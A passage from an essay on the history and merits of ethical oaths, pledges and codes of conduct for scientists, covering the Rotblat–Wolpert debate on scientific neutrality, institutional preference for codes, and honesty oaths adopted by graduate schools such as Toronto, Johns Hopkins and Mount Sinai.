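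Humboldt still uses the Graduation Pledge. Before the ceremony, staff give pins, pledge cards and green satin ribbons to graduates who want to take it, according to Cal Poly Humboldt's *Graduation Pledge*. It is less clear how many other campuses still use it. Like the engineers' rings, the pledge has lasted where an organisation supports it and it has a fixed place in the ceremony. It also suits graduates in every subject and does not require them to give up a career.

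### Is science neutral?

Rotblat's opponents objected less to the wording of the pledge than to the idea that scientists need one. Wolpert had set out his view in a newspaper column, *Ethics don't come into it* (Wolpert, 1998), and he developed it in his reply to Rotblat. His argument has four premises:

1. Scientific knowledge is neither good nor bad. If genes influence behaviour, that is simply how the world is.
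2. Science aims to understand things and technology to make them, and ethical problems arise only when people apply science.
3. Scientists cannot predict what they will discover or how others will apply it.
4. Scientists should not make ethical decisions on the public's behalf, and they seldom have the power to. Industry and government hold the money, and in a democracy elected representatives should decide.

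Wolpert concluded that scientists have the same duties as other citizens, plus a duty to make their work and its possible applications public. Rotblat called this kind of detachment immoral, because it "eschews personal responsibility for the likely consequences of one's actions".

Rotblat attacked the slogan that science is neutral, but he could do so without denying that knowledge is neutral. The recipe for a nerve gas is only a fact about chemistry, but a chemist who spends two years looking for it has made a choice that other people can judge. To show that such a search is blameless, Wolpert needed not only knowledge to be neutral but also research to be separate from its applications, or the applications to be unforeseeable.

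Rotblat replied that science and technology were no longer separate. Decades used to pass between a discovery and its use, and different people did the two jobs. By the 1990s, he argued, applications could follow immediately, and the same scientists often pursued them. He exaggerated when he called the distinction "largely non-existent", since many astronomers still do research with no foreseeable product. But a pledge would have a purpose even if the distinction had disappeared in only a few fields, such as genetics.

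Wolpert used cloning as his example of unpredictability. In the 1960s biologists put the nuclei of older frog cells into eggs to find out whether genes are lost or switched off for good as an embryo develops. Some of the eggs grew into frogs, and the fact that they were clones was incidental to the experiment. The example is convincing, because these biologists could not have been expected to foresee the later controversy. But Wolpert also wanted scientists to tell the public about possible applications, which requires them to foresee some. His argument holds only if all applications are unpredictable, because Rotblat's required only that some be likely.

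Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, makes a similar point with arms sales. A government deciding whether to let manufacturers sell weapons to rebels in a civil war cannot know how the weapons will be used in the long term, but few people would say it may therefore ignore the question. He also doubts that the value of knowledge outweighs everything else, because it would follow that societies should fund health care only as far as it helped science.

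Wolpert's best premise is the democratic one, that a small group of experts, whose ethical beliefs may differ from the public's, should not decide which technologies everyone else may have. But a scientist who declines a job does not make that decision for anyone, because the government can still hire somebody else. Publishing the possible applications may also leave the public too little time to decide. The journalist George Monbiot, who criticised Wolpert by name, argued in *Science with Scruples* (Monbiot, 1997) that if society waits until a technology is available, "technology will have taken the ethical decisions for us", because people who find a product useful will demand it and their ethics will adapt.

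Legay had told the drafters in Buenos Aires that scientists were powerless, and Wolpert came close to agreeing. By contrast, Rotblat quoted Solly Zuckerman, for many years the British government's chief scientific adviser, who thought that ideas for new warheads came from "the man in the laboratory" and not from commanders. In 2012, scientists who had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. Douglas points out that any of them could have ended it by resuming the work. Even a delay of months might give governments time to prepare rules or defences.

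Douglas finds more promise in a division of labour, in which regulators assess how people might use research and scientists carry it out. But this works only if regulators make that assessment, and research ethics committees usually check how scientists treat their human subjects, not whether someone could misuse the results. Even with good regulators, he argues, scientists should make at least a brief assessment when the risk of misuse is clear and severe. He tentatively concludes that most researchers can usually ignore the risk of misuse, but not in the cases that people worry about. This vindicates Wolpert's frog biologists and makes the pledge's promise to consider ethics look reasonable, at least for scientists in dangerous fields, though it doesn't show that they need to sign a pledge.

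At a meeting of laureates in 2011, Ehsan Ullah, a medical researcher from Pakistan, asked Jean-Marie Lehn, who shared the 1987 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, about an oath. Lehn replied with a shorter version of the neutrality argument, saying that research aims first at understanding, that any knowledge can be misused, and that he saw no need for an oath. But when the question turned to nuclear weapons, he said it would be "OK" if everybody took an oath and refused to do the research. This fits his principle, because weapons research does not aim first at understanding. But it is hard to get everybody to refuse, as the boycott of Star Wars money showed. Rotblat's hopes depended on the same condition, since he said in Oslo that the arms race would be over if *all* scientists heeded Bethe's call.

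### What the bomb proves

Both sides cited the atomic bomb, but the physicists who discovered fission were in a different position from the scientists who built the weapon. The discovery supports Wolpert, because those physicists had no weapon in mind. A pledge against intended harm would not have stopped them, and it is hard to see what they should have done differently.

The scientists at Los Alamos knew they were making a bomb. Their work was technology under Wolpert's distinction between science and technology, so the neutrality of science does not excuse them. Wolpert accepted this in 1998, when he wrote that scientists have the same ethical choices as everyone else about whether to work on weapons. He and Rotblat therefore disagreed less than it appears, since both thought that joining a weapons laboratory was a moral decision.

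In his reply to Rotblat, Wolpert asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for refusing to build the bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. This is a strong objection to a promise never to work on such weapons. But it does not support neutrality, because it holds scientists responsible for the consequences of refusing. If they are responsible for those, they can hardly avoid responsibility for the consequences of taking part.

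The bomb also shows a weakness in Wolpert's idea that scientists should inform the public and let it decide. The Manhattan Project was secret, so its scientists could not tell voters about the weapon without breaking the law. Rotblat's answer to secrecy was whistle-blowing, though he knew that whistle-blowers could be severely punished. Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons work, received an 18-year sentence and spent most of it in solitary confinement.

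Rotblat read the pledge he recommended as ruling out work on nuclear weapons, so it would have kept him from joining the Manhattan Project, which he had believed was necessary. He could reply that the danger from Germany was exceptional, but the pledge makes no exceptions. His resignation fits the pledge much better. He had joined for a particular reason and left when that reason disappeared, and a promise to keep considering the ethics of one's work should lead a scientist to do the same.

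In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, the astronomer Martin Rees praised Rotblat, Bethe and Victor Weisskopf for trying to control the powers they had helped to unleash. Rotblat had resigned during the war, but Bethe and Weisskopf had not. In Rees's view, scientists who help to create something dangerous take on a duty to limit the damage, whether or not they were right to create it. The European Physical Society's oath includes a duty of this kind, but the Student Pugwash pledge does not.

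## Why scientific bodies preferred codes to oaths

The president of the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) signed the London oath in 1987. By 1999 ICSU had become the International Council for Science, and its ethics committee saw no reason to begin with an oath. The committee wrote a background paper for that summer's World Conference on Science in Budapest, where Rotblat also spoke. The paper came out the next year as *Ethics and the responsibility of science* (Evers, 2000).

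The committee argued that a person who takes an oath promises to follow some principle, and that an ethical principle has to apply to everybody in relevantly similar circumstances. A set of such principles makes up a code, which the people it covers can follow with or without swearing to it at a ceremony. In *Formulating International Ethical Guidelines for Science (ICSU-SCRES)*, Evers therefore called oaths "conceptually secondary to codes" and concluded that scientists should analyse codes before discussing whether to swear to them.

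She was right that drafters need a principle before they ask anyone to swear to it, but this is not an argument against oaths. The physicists who boycotted Star Wars funding put the rule and the promise in the same sentence, without needing a code first. A plea published by British Pugwash (2003) called for both, asking for an ethical code for scientists that would also be "formulated in some sort of a Hippocratic Oath".

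Evers also described a way to address the worry that oaths make ethics look optional, which is to require everyone to swear one before joining what she called a "society of honor". Critics found this image antiquated, but that is a weak objection, since large numbers of Canadian engineers still attend an old-fashioned ceremony with an anvil. American scientists had a much better reason to dislike compulsory oaths.

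### The American review

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held a meeting on oaths in 2000. Margot Iverson reported for the association in April 2001 that participants broadly agreed that scientists should be tolerant but not patronising towards people who draft oaths. But the participants also thought that an oath posed "very serious risks for the scientific community".

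The association returned to the subject on 19 February 2001, with a symposium at its annual conference in San Francisco. Within about two weeks its committee on scientific freedom and responsibility had decided that an oath was neither practical nor useful. The committee's new chairman, Lester Crawford, told Farrar that it would drop the matter because there was "such tepid interest in it" among scientists.

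Participants in the 2000 meeting raised six objections to an oath. One was that it would be ineffective, which experiments could test. Another was that creating knowledge is separate from using it, which was Wolpert's argument against Rotblat. The other four concerned how an oath would affect science as an institution.

Some participants expected an oath to make scientists look good without changing how they behave. *Establishing a code of conduct in the life sciences* (2007), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, likewise calls an oath for biologists "nice window dressing". *Ethical Challenges of Medicine and Health on the Internet* reports that supporters recommended an oath for its symbolic value, which partly concedes this criticism.

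But codes can also be adopted for show. Irving Lerch, who spoke at the San Francisco symposium, observed that learned societies were producing more codes as they sensed public unease, which they usually measured by research budgets and student numbers. At a meeting in UNESCO's Bangkok office in May 2006, fifty people from 14 countries agreed that codes give useful guidance but are "not sufficient to ensure good conduct", and that teaching ethics matters more (Macer, 2006, *Report of the UNESCO Bangkok Consultation Meeting on Codes of Ethics*). Filippa Corneliussen, who studied the codes for research that splices DNA from different organisms, also doubted that codes were enough, according to CORDIS's *Science and security in the 21st century*.

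An institution can more easily attach a penalty to a code than to an oath. Warwick Anderson, then a dean at Monash University, told the Bangkok meeting that a forthcoming Australian code for research would not be a law, but that universities would have to follow it under their contracts with the two national funding councils. A funder could demand an oath in the same way, but to decide when somebody had broken it, the funder would need a text about as detailed as a code.

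Another fear was that people could use an oath to shut down research they disliked, such as work on embryonic stem cells. The Student Pugwash pledge forbids using one's education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings". Obtaining stem cells from a human embryo destroys it, so someone who regards an embryo as a human being could accuse a stem cell researcher of breaking the pledge. If the pledge is voluntary, the researcher can answer that they never understood it that way, and the accusation has no further effect. An oath could be used to stop research only if some authority both required it and decided what it meant.

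Lerch doubted that anyone could guide science "in the name of social virtue" without giving power over it to an "authoritarian meritocracy". He argued that cultures and religions interpret the same words differently, so work one group finds socially constructive is "blatant exploitation or ineffective drivel" to another. He concluded that people would have to keep renegotiating any such rules as circumstances and customs change. Lerch did not say so himself, but this favours codes, because a society can amend its code for all its members at once, while scientists who have sworn an oath have promised to keep its original wording.

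Lerch also explained that many eminent scientists disliked the idea of an oath because they remembered the loyalty oaths of the 1950s, whose results he called disastrous. American universities had made staff swear that they were not Communists, and people who refused could lose their jobs.

The comparison is unfair to a voluntary pledge, because the loyalty oaths concerned people's politics, not their scientific work, and the harm came from punishing those who refused. But it is a fair warning about the remedy Evers described. If everyone has to swear an oath to become a scientist, anyone who refuses is shut out of science, however honest they are. An institution therefore cannot satisfy both sets of critics, since a voluntary oath will miss the people least inclined to behave well and a compulsory one will punish some who would have behaved well anyway. A code avoids this problem because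 it can apply to people who have never promised anything, which is probably the best reason the scientific bodies had for preferring codes.

Some scientists would refuse on principle to swear any oath. Quakers, for example, have traditionally refused because they think swearing implies a lower standard of honesty the rest of the time. Courts let such people affirm instead, and a university could do the same or call its text a promise. Neither change would help a scientist who thinks no employer or university should ask for declarations of virtue. A voluntary scheme would let this person decline, but colleagues may draw conclusions if nearly everyone else in the department has signed.

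The last of the four objections was that scientists would never agree on what an oath should contain. Vivian Weil, who had also served on ICSU's ethics committee, told the San Francisco symposium that her collection of 101 texts showed how hard it would be to agree on a common oath. Medicine has managed without a common text, however, and because Weil's texts were mostly codes, they are equally good evidence that scientists would never agree on a common code.

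Large groups of scientists have agreed on some things. In 2005 more than 60 national science academies endorsed principles for writing codes on biosecurity, including an obligation to do no harm, according to Scoop's *International Scientists Call To Do No Harm* (2005). In 2010 the European Science Foundation presented a code of conduct for research integrity agreed by 30 countries (*A new code of conduct for researchers* (2010)). That code covers good practice and misconduct. It is much easier to agree that nobody should invent data than to agree about missiles or embryos, so disagreement among scientists is a strong objection to an oath of social responsibility but a fairly weak one to an oath of honesty.

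The "tepid interest" Crawford cited was a different kind of reason, because an unpopular oath could still be a good one. He was probably right about the scientific community as a whole, but some young scientists were keener. Rotblat pointed to their support and added that cloning and genetically modified food were making the effects of science more direct. CORDIS's *Marie Curie Fellows vote to take ethical oath* reported that the Marie Curie Fellowship Association, whose members had held European Union grants for promising young researchers, voted overwhelmingly to adopt an oath to do research that is not to the detriment of humanity. The vote included only people who had chosen to join the association, and nobody polled scientists at random.

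Peter Blair, who ran the research society Sigma Xi, doubted that any oath could apply widely, but he told Farrar that the discussions leading towards one might be more important than the oath itself. When the committee dropped the subject, it gave up those discussions as well as the oath.

### UNESCO's declaration

UNESCO and ICSU organised the Budapest conference, whose declaration called for "a code of ethics" based on human rights norms. The accompanying plan of action said that young scientists should be "appropriately encouraged" to respect the basic ethical principles of science. It did not mention a graduation oath there, although that would have been a natural place for one. COMEST's *The Teaching of Ethics* quotes both passages.

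In 1997 UNESCO set up an advisory commission, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, known by its French acronym, COMEST. Its 18 appointed members come from different professions and parts of the world, and representatives of scientific organisations sit with them, according to *COMEST* (Sydnes, 2021). After Budapest, the commission and ICSU were to follow up the call for ethical standards.

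Terrorism made work on codes more urgent. In October 2001 the UN Secretary-General formed a working group on terrorism, and in February 2003 a meeting of UN agencies in Paris recommended codes of conduct for scientists and engineers. The United States had already walked out of negotiations to add inspections or sanctions to the treaty against biological weapons in July 2001, and its representatives had then pressed for a voluntary code for biologists instead. Legay had warned the drafters in Buenos Aires that an oath would let politicians put all the responsibility on scientists, and the American position suggests that a code can do so just as well.

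In April 2004, UNESCO's governing board asked for a study of whether to write an international declaration on science ethics that would serve as a basis for a code. Thirteen experts, including a representative of Legay's old organisation, the World Federation of Scientific Workers, met in Paris on 7 March 2005. UNESCO's *Report by the Director-General on the advisability of elaborating an international declaration* (2005) sets out their conclusions.

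The experts divided the ethical problems of science into internal ones about how scientists behave, including honesty and integrity, and external ones about science and society, including the misuse of results. They proposed that UNESCO write a general declaration on the external problems, and that academies and professional organisations write their own codes on the internal ones. The declaration would not be binding, because science changes quickly and a non-binding text would attract the most governments. The experts thought it was too early to discuss its contents.

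They also acknowledged that codes of conduct are "by their very nature voluntary" unless a law or some means of enforcement supports them. This undermines the complaint that oaths make ethics look optional, because an unenforced code is at least as optional as an oath, and the people it covers may never have read it.

The declaration did not get much further. In 2006 the board accepted COMEST's advice to remind governments of the 1974 Recommendation on the Status of Scientific Researchers, which they had already adopted, and to leave codes to governments and scientists. In the meantime, UNESCO was to work out a "general ethical framework". A 2009 draft of COMEST's *Report on Science Ethics* described the 1974 text as dated. Its drafters had assumed that governments pay for most science and that the main danger was the arms race, and they had written nothing about including women.

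The draft report does not discuss oaths, but it also contains a good argument against relying on them. COMEST argued that institutions should make ethical behaviour routine, rather than a kind of "heroism" open only to virtuous people. It thought researchers were more likely to behave well if they had proper training and secure jobs. A promise made at graduation acts only on the individual, and can do little for a researcher whose contract is about to end and whose supervisor wants a positive result before then.

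The commission preferred teaching. It wanted every science student to take at least one ethics course, with essays that a qualified teacher would read. It also wanted doctoral students to consider the ethical issues their own dissertations raised. This is much more work than an oath. Research fellows in a Norwegian programme, many of them among the best in their fields, repeatedly found that their ethics dissertation took longer than their science dissertation. Both sides in the debate agreed on the value of teaching. Rotblat believed that courses had to come before a pledge, and Lerch wanted ethics to be part of every scientist's education.

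Codes also met with little enthusiasm. UNESCO challenged the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the world body for chemists, to write a code for its field. Leiv Sydnes, a former IUPAC president, recalls that a group of members had a draft ready by 2008, but the leadership did not want a traditional code. The group rewrote it as a "Living Code of Conduct", failed to get it approved as a formal recommendation, and published it in IUPAC's magazine in 2011. The Living Code influenced a later set of guidelines for chemists, agreed at The Hague, which IUPAC signed.

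In November 2011, twelve years after the first Budapest declaration, scientists and parliamentarians at the World Science Forum in Budapest were still calling for a universal code on the rights, freedom and responsibilities of scientists. Mićo Tatalović reported that they wanted countries to build it into their laws.

In 2017 UNESCO replaced the 1974 text with the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers. Like its predecessor, it is a non-binding recommendation to governments, so scientists do not have to swear or sign anything. *Enhancing the right to science* reports that UNESCO's board has since called for stronger implementation, and that its member states have set up a programme on the freedom and safety of researchers. The programme's emphasis on protecting scientists differs from that of Rotblat's oath, which was meant to protect other people from what scientists make.

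### Sulston's oath and King's code

In 2001 John Sulston, who led the British part of the Human Genome Project, suggested that scientists might benefit from "a clear professional code of conduct – a Hippocratic oath as it were". Those who took it would promise to cause no harm and to be wholly truthful in public. It was also meant to protect them from employers who preferred them to be "economical with the truth". Sulston was worried about public distrust of scientists and about the conflicts of interest that arise when companies exploit research for profit.

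Suppose a drug company asks a pharmacologist to tell journalists that a new painkiller has no serious side effects, when she knows of several. If she has sworn to be truthful in public, she can refuse by pointing to a duty the company knew about when it hired her. A duty of honesty gives her better grounds to refuse than a general duty to humanity, because her employer can hardly tell a tribunal that she should have lied. But the oath would help her only if a court, a professional body or her colleagues took her side.

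Some codes provide such support directly. At the Bangkok meeting, Nadja Tollemache, a member of COMEST, described the code of New Zealand's food scientists, which provides advocates or "buddies" to advise and support people who take an ethical stand against an employer. She thought it could be a model, particularly for young professionals. An advocate would probably help the pharmacologist more than an oath would, although she could have both.

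Ray Spier, professor of science and engineering ethics at the University of Surrey, opposed Sulston's idea, saying "Oaths are not the way ahead." He was preparing a 20-point code of conduct at the time. Sulston had used "code" and "oath" for the same thing, so the two men may have disagreed mainly about whether scientists should have to swear to a code.

The British government chose a code, which its chief scientific adviser, David King, drafted with a small group of senior scientists. The Council for Science and Technology, the government's top advisory body on science, consulted universities, funders, schools and trade unions about it in 2005. Pincock's *Scientists praise new UK ethics code* reported that the government expected to launch it in March 2006. King presented the final version in York in September 2007. By then Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean cloning researcher, had been caught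 committing fraud, which gave King another reason to want public confidence in the honesty of scientists.

The code, Council for Science and Technology's *Rigour, respect and responsibility* (2007), has seven principles, here in shortened form:

1. Work with skill and care, and keep skills up to date.
2. Take steps to prevent corruption and misconduct, and declare conflicts of interest.
3. Be alert to how research affects the work of other people, and respect their rights and reputations.
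4. Ensure that the work is lawful and justified.
5. Minimise and justify any adverse effect on people, animals and the natural environment.
6. Discuss the issues that science raises for society, and listen to other people's concerns.
7. Do not knowingly mislead anyone about scientific matters, or allow others to be misled.

Unlike the Student Pugwash pledge, the fifth principle covers unintended harm, so the engineer at the power station could not leave out a cheap cooling tower. The code is much more lenient than the pledge on weapons, because work on nuclear warheads is lawful in Britain for people the government employs to do it, and a scientist who believes in deterrence would call it justified.

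The seventh principle would apply to Sulston's case. The pharmacologist may not mislead the journalists or ignore a colleague who does, but the code does not protect her job. Martin Taylor, vice-president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, thought the code could give a junior researcher a context for reporting a senior one. Robert Terry of the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research funder, thought it was too general to offer whistle-blowers real protection, and also hard to enforce. Terry was more convincing, because a junior researcher needs someone to complain to and the code names nobody. He still considered it useful as "a place to hang the debate about research ethics". The Royal Society similarly valued it as a way to remind scientists of their responsibilities (*New Ethical Code for Scientists* (2006)).

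Several newspapers and websites, including BioEdge in *Hippocratic Oath for Scientists Proposed*, called King's code a Hippocratic oath. Strictly speaking this was a mistake, because nobody swears to it. But in practice it worked much like a pledge, because it applied only to the individuals and institutions that chose to adopt it, whereas a professional society's code applies to all its members.

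Government scientists tried the code in a pilot that began in late 2005. A spokesman for the government's science office, which was promoting the code, described the response as overwhelmingly positive but admitted that some groups were keener than others. The council did not intend the code to replace existing ones. Organisations such as the Wellcome Trust already had more detailed guidelines, including advice on handling allegations of misconduct, so they had little need of seven general principles, though smaller bodies could make more use of them. The Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust, a British research charity, endorses the code in its *Code of science ethics* and promises to "aim to abide by" it in all its work. It is unclear how many other organisations have done the same.

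## Honesty oaths written for graduate students

In the 2000s graduate schools in North America began to use oaths that focused on honesty rather than weapons. The drafters were worried about plagiarism, invented data and public distrust of scientists' motives. Students usually take these oaths during their training, within a single department or medical school, so the drafters did not have to persuade a whole profession to adopt them. France went much further by requiring new PhDs in every field to promise integrity (Gardner, 2022, *Does a Research Oath for Doctoral Students Make Sense?*).

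### The Toronto oath

In September 2007 new graduate students at the University of Toronto's Institute of Medical Science recited an oath for the first time. Karen Davis, the institute's graduate coordinator, and three colleagues published it in the journal *Science* the following June. Sandwalk's *A Graduate Student Oath* (2008), a blog post by the Toronto biochemist Larry Moran, reprints its three declarations:

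1. *Pride*: students declare their pride in belonging to "the international community of research scholars".
2. *Integrity*: they promise never to let "financial gain, competitiveness, or ambition" cloud their judgement in research.
3. *Pursuit*: they will seek knowledge "for the greater good", but without harming their colleagues, their supervisors, the subjects of their research or scholars in general.

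Students then affirm that they will follow the university's research policies. They also have to take a course on ethics.

Blogs Unicamp's *Ainda Sobre Cientistas Éticos* (2008) quotes the drafters' reasons for writing the oath. They mentioned nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and cloning, but most of their concerns were about academic life. They said that the internet had made copying easier, that scientific training had become a "pressure cooker", and that students seemed to take plagiarism and fraud less seriously than earlier generations had. Davis also worried about researchers who shape experiments and papers to help drug companies sell more drugs. This concern fits poorly with an oath taken only by new students, who seldom negotiate with drug companies.

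One of Moran's readers asked whether the professors had to take the oath too. Moran replied that they did not, because university policies already bound them legally, but that he would support a faculty oath if students wanted one. Another reader thought it pointless to make students profess pride, a state of mind they might not have. A third wanted concrete promises, such as never going to dinner or a hockey game with drug company representatives. Moran asked whether he could still go to a barbecue held by his next-door neighbour, who worked for a drug company.

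The third declaration has a worse problem in its phrase about colleagues, which Scientific Misconduct's *Now why should I have a problem with this?* (2008) called "perverse" because ethical behaviour often harms unscrupulous colleagues. The blogger asked whether Nancy Olivieri, a Toronto doctor who had gone public about the risks of a drug she was testing, should have hidden her findings to spare such colleagues. The drafters presumably meant harming colleagues unfairly, such as by stealing their ideas, and adding the word "unfairly" would have met the objection. The blogger also thought that universities needed an oath more than junior scientists did, and wrote one in which the University of Toronto promises never to bully or fire scientists who behave with integrity. grrlscientist's *A Hippocratic Oath For Scientists* passed on a similar complaint, that the corruption was systemic and came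 from running science as a business.

According to the University of Toronto's *2024 IMS Fall Orientation* (2024), students still take the oath, and its wording has not changed. The university's *IMS Student Orientation* programme for 2022 allotted five minutes to the ceremony.

### The Johns Hopkins oath and public trust

Students at Johns Hopkins University wrote an oath mainly to improve the public's opinion of scientists. *A Scientist's Oath* (Bettridge, Cook and colleagues, 2018), published in *Molecular Cell*, presents the oath and the survey evidence behind it.

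Americans respect science as an institution, ranking it second only to the military in a long-running survey of public confidence. But only 27% of Americans had more than "some" trust that scientists do research in the best interests of humanity, and only 23% had that much trust in scientists' impartiality on matters of public debate. By contrast, 69% thought doctors had high or very high ethical standards. In a study of how Americans see different professions, doctors scored well for competence and warmth, while scientists scored well for competence but poorly for warmth. Scientists and the public also disagreed about particular subjects, such as genetically modified food, which 88% of scientists but only 37% of American adults thought was safe to eat.

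Bettridge and colleagues blamed much of this on scientists' reluctance to engage with the public. In one poll, 81% of Americans could not name a living scientist. The paper also criticised scientists for treating ethical questions, such as gene editing and the use of animals, as internal matters for specialists. Because doctors are trusted and known for taking an oath, Bettridge and colleagues believed a similar oath would promote trust in scientists.

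The evidence for that last step is weak. Bettridge and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors may seem warmer than scientists because patients meet them. Lawyers also swear an oath when they enter their profession, yet the study of warmth and competence put them in the same category as scientists. The figures give scientists a good reason to talk to the public more, but they don't show that an oath would help.

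The graduate student association at the medical school introduced the oath in 2014, at a "coating ceremony" for students who had passed their qualifying examinations. It asked students which values to include, and it reviews the text regularly. The oath has eight promises. Students pledge "an uncompromising respect for truth", integrity and respect for their peers. They promise to value their work's contribution to science, never to violate public trust for recognition or advancement, and to build an inclusive community. They also promise to honour earlier scientists and become role models themselves, and to remember that their work is for advancing knowledge and benefiting humanity.

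The remaining promise, the only one about public engagement, is to acknowledge one's role as "an ambassador of science to the public" and to try to be honest, respectful and unbiased in it. It does not require scientists to engage with the public. A student who never speaks to anyone outside the laboratory could keep the promise, although Bettridge and colleagues had identified such students as the problem.

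Biomedical PhD students at Johns Hopkins also recite the oath at graduation, where medical students recite the Hippocratic Oath. The coating ceremony still took place in 2023, with families, peers and mentors as witnesses, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Coating Ceremony* (2023).

### Borrowed words and white coats

Departments have borrowed from one another's oaths. The *Graduate Student Oath* (2022) from the University of North Carolina's Department of Microbiology & Immunology credits the Toronto oath, a West Virginia University oath published in *Science* in 2003, and a Boston University oath published in 2013. Two of its promises are almost identical to those in the Johns Hopkins oath, so both groups probably took them from an earlier text.

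Stanford Biosciences adapted the Johns Hopkins oath for its own students, adding "profit" to the list of temptations and dropping the promise to value one's own work. It also added a promise to treat oneself and one's colleagues with kindness when experiments fail. That is sensible in an oath about honesty, since a student who expects humiliation for a failed experiment has more reason to hide it. First-year students took the oath in white lab coats in September 2019 (Erickson, 2019, *Donning lab coats, new graduate students embark on bioscience studies*). The University of North Texas Health Science Center added another version of the oath to its graduation ceremony (UNTHSC, *SBS PhD graduates will recite "The Biomedical Scientist's Oath" at commencement*).

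A group of students at Penn State's medical college spent a year working on an oath after reading an article in *Science*, according to Penn State Health News' *College of Medicine holds Graduate Student Oath Ceremony* (2015). Seventy new students took the oath in August 2018 (Penn State Health News, *New College of Medicine graduate students take oath to uphold integrity*, 2018).

Mount Sinai (2018), a medical school and hospital group in New York, announced its first lab coat ceremony for PhD students as a counterpart to the white coat ceremony for medical students. It later reported that the new students had recited an oath at the ceremony. The main speaker, the virologist Vincent Racaniello, wrote in virology.ws' *A Hippocratic oath for scientists* that the students' mentors recited an oath as well, which partly answered the question Moran's reader had asked about professors. The ceremony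 continues, and Mount Sinai's *Alec C. Kimmelman, MD, PhD, keynote speaker* describes one on Thursday 4 September, which must have been in 2025.

Students at the University of Puerto Rico instead take an oath shortly before graduation. On 30 May 2024, 12 biomedical scientists took their own oath at the same event as 95 new doctors, according to Frontera (2024), in *The Oath Ceremony of the 2024 Graduating Class*. Frontera told them that a group of students and professors had written the scientists' oath 23 years before, which makes it about six years older than Toronto's. Universidad de Puerto Rico Escuela de Medicina's *Ceremonia de Juramentación Clase 2020* (2020) credits an oath dated 2001 to Miguel A. Arroyo Cazurro, who was probably one of that group.

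In early 2017, PBS published an oath in an essay for its science programme NOVA. The oath has no ceremony. Its author, a research scientist, had watched her brother swear a lawyer's oath and wondered why scientists had none. She was also responding to a bad year for science, in which journals had retracted more than 600 articles. Unlike most earlier drafters, she thought an oath should focus on producing knowledge and not only on preventing harm. She admitted that there was no clear way to penalise a scientist who broke it.

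### Promise by promise

The Mount Sinai text in the table comes from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *Lab Coat Ceremony* (2022) programme.

| | Toronto | Johns Hopkins | NOVA | Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest results | Follow university policies | Uncompromising respect for truth | Do not distort facts; use statistics rigorously; minimise bias | Honesty, objectivity and rigour |
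| Temptations to resist | Money, competitiveness, ambition | Recognition, advancement | Personal gain, ideology, financial purposes | Money, ambition |
| Credit | Nothing specific | Honour earlier scientists' contributions | Give credit where it is due | Fully acknowledge others' contributions |
| Colleagues | Do nothing to their detriment | Respect them; include everyone | Judge others' work objectively | Collaborate respectfully, without prejudice |
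| Uses of research | Pursue knowledge for the greater good | Remember that the work is for humanity's benefit | Take responsibility for "downstream social implications" | Do not let money or ambition cause harm to society |

All four texts touch on how people use research, but only the NOVA text makes the scientist answerable for it. A Johns Hopkins graduate who believed a missile would keep the peace could design it while keeping the benefit of humanity in mind. Mount Sinai's promise covers harm to society only when money or ambition leads to it, so it would not apply to a scientist who does something dangerous out of curiosity.

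The North Carolina oath is stricter than any of these. Students promise to "strive always to ensure" that their results benefit humanity and "cause no harm". As the sceptical scientists at McGill had pointed out in 2000, nobody can guarantee that about basic research, so students can keep the promise only because it is a promise to "strive".

### The inconvenient mouse

A student is testing whether a drug slows tumour growth in twelve mice. It seems to work in eleven of them, but the twelfth mouse's tumour grows unusually fast, and with that mouse included the average effect is no longer statistically significant. The student's supervisor, who has a grant to renew, says to leave the mouse out and not to mention it.

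If the mouse had received the wrong dose, the student could exclude it and explain why in the paper. But nothing went wrong with this mouse, and leaving it out would mislead readers.

The Toronto oath is surprisingly weak here because it warns students about their own ambition, while the ambition in this case is mostly the supervisor's. Read literally, the promise never to pursue knowledge to the detriment of supervisors counts against publishing the full result, since the supervisor could lose the grant. The student's best argument for publishing it is the closing promise to follow university policies. The Johns Hopkins oath is clearer, because its promise of uncompromising respect for truth rules out secretly dropping the mouse. Mount Sinai's promise of honesty and objectivity is also clearer than the Toronto oath.

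The NOVA text fits the case best because it includes promises to be statistically rigorous and to minimise "my own and others' biases", which covers the supervisor's. But none of the four texts covers what the student should do if the supervisor insists.

Existing rules forbid what the supervisor wants. American federal regulations count omitting data as falsification if the record no longer represents the research accurately, and a researcher found to have done this can lose access to federal grants. The oaths carry no such penalty. Moran thought an oath at least prevents people from claiming afterwards that they didn't know better. One of his readers asked whether a signed code of ethics would do that just as well, and it probably would.

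An oath taken in front of mentors might also help by giving the student something to remind the supervisor of. "I promised not to do this, and you were there" is easier to say than "you are asking me to commit fraud". It takes experiments to find out whether people who have made such promises behave more honestly. Even if they do, the supervisor still has a lot of power over the student's degree and future jobs, so a student who refuses needs somebody else to turn to.

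Toronto has an office that gives students confidential advice about conflicts with supervisors and can direct them to the relevant policies. This is likely to be more useful than the oath. The office also offers mediation, which suits a dispute about how often to meet but not one about fraud, where no compromise is acceptable.

Mount Sinai's separate faculty pledge might help a little. In the 2022 version, teachers promise the "highest professional standards" in dealing with students and promise not to tolerate abuse or exploitation of them. Pressing a student to falsify results surely breaks that promise, although the pledge does not mention honest research.

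### A promise about dangerous viruses

In February 2025 Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist, brought the idea of harm back into an oath for PhDs. He was writing for Biosafety Now, a group concerned about gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a virus more infectious or more deadly. In his oath, which Wain-Hobson, in *A Hippocratic oath for PhDs*, wanted students to take at the end of their thesis examination, they acknowledge that society underpins science and make two promises:

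1. They will not use their education or research "for any purpose that may harm humans, animals or plants".
2. If other people could use their work to cause harm, they will share their concerns with university staff.

Wain-Hobson thought it made no sense to insist on an oath for doctors but not for virologists, because a virologist's work could cause far more deaths. Even a murderous doctor usually kills few people, and Wain-Hobson considered Harold Shipman, the British doctor who killed more than 200, an exception. COVID killed more than 20 million. A man-made virus one-thousandth as deadly would still kill over 20,000, more than the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–16.

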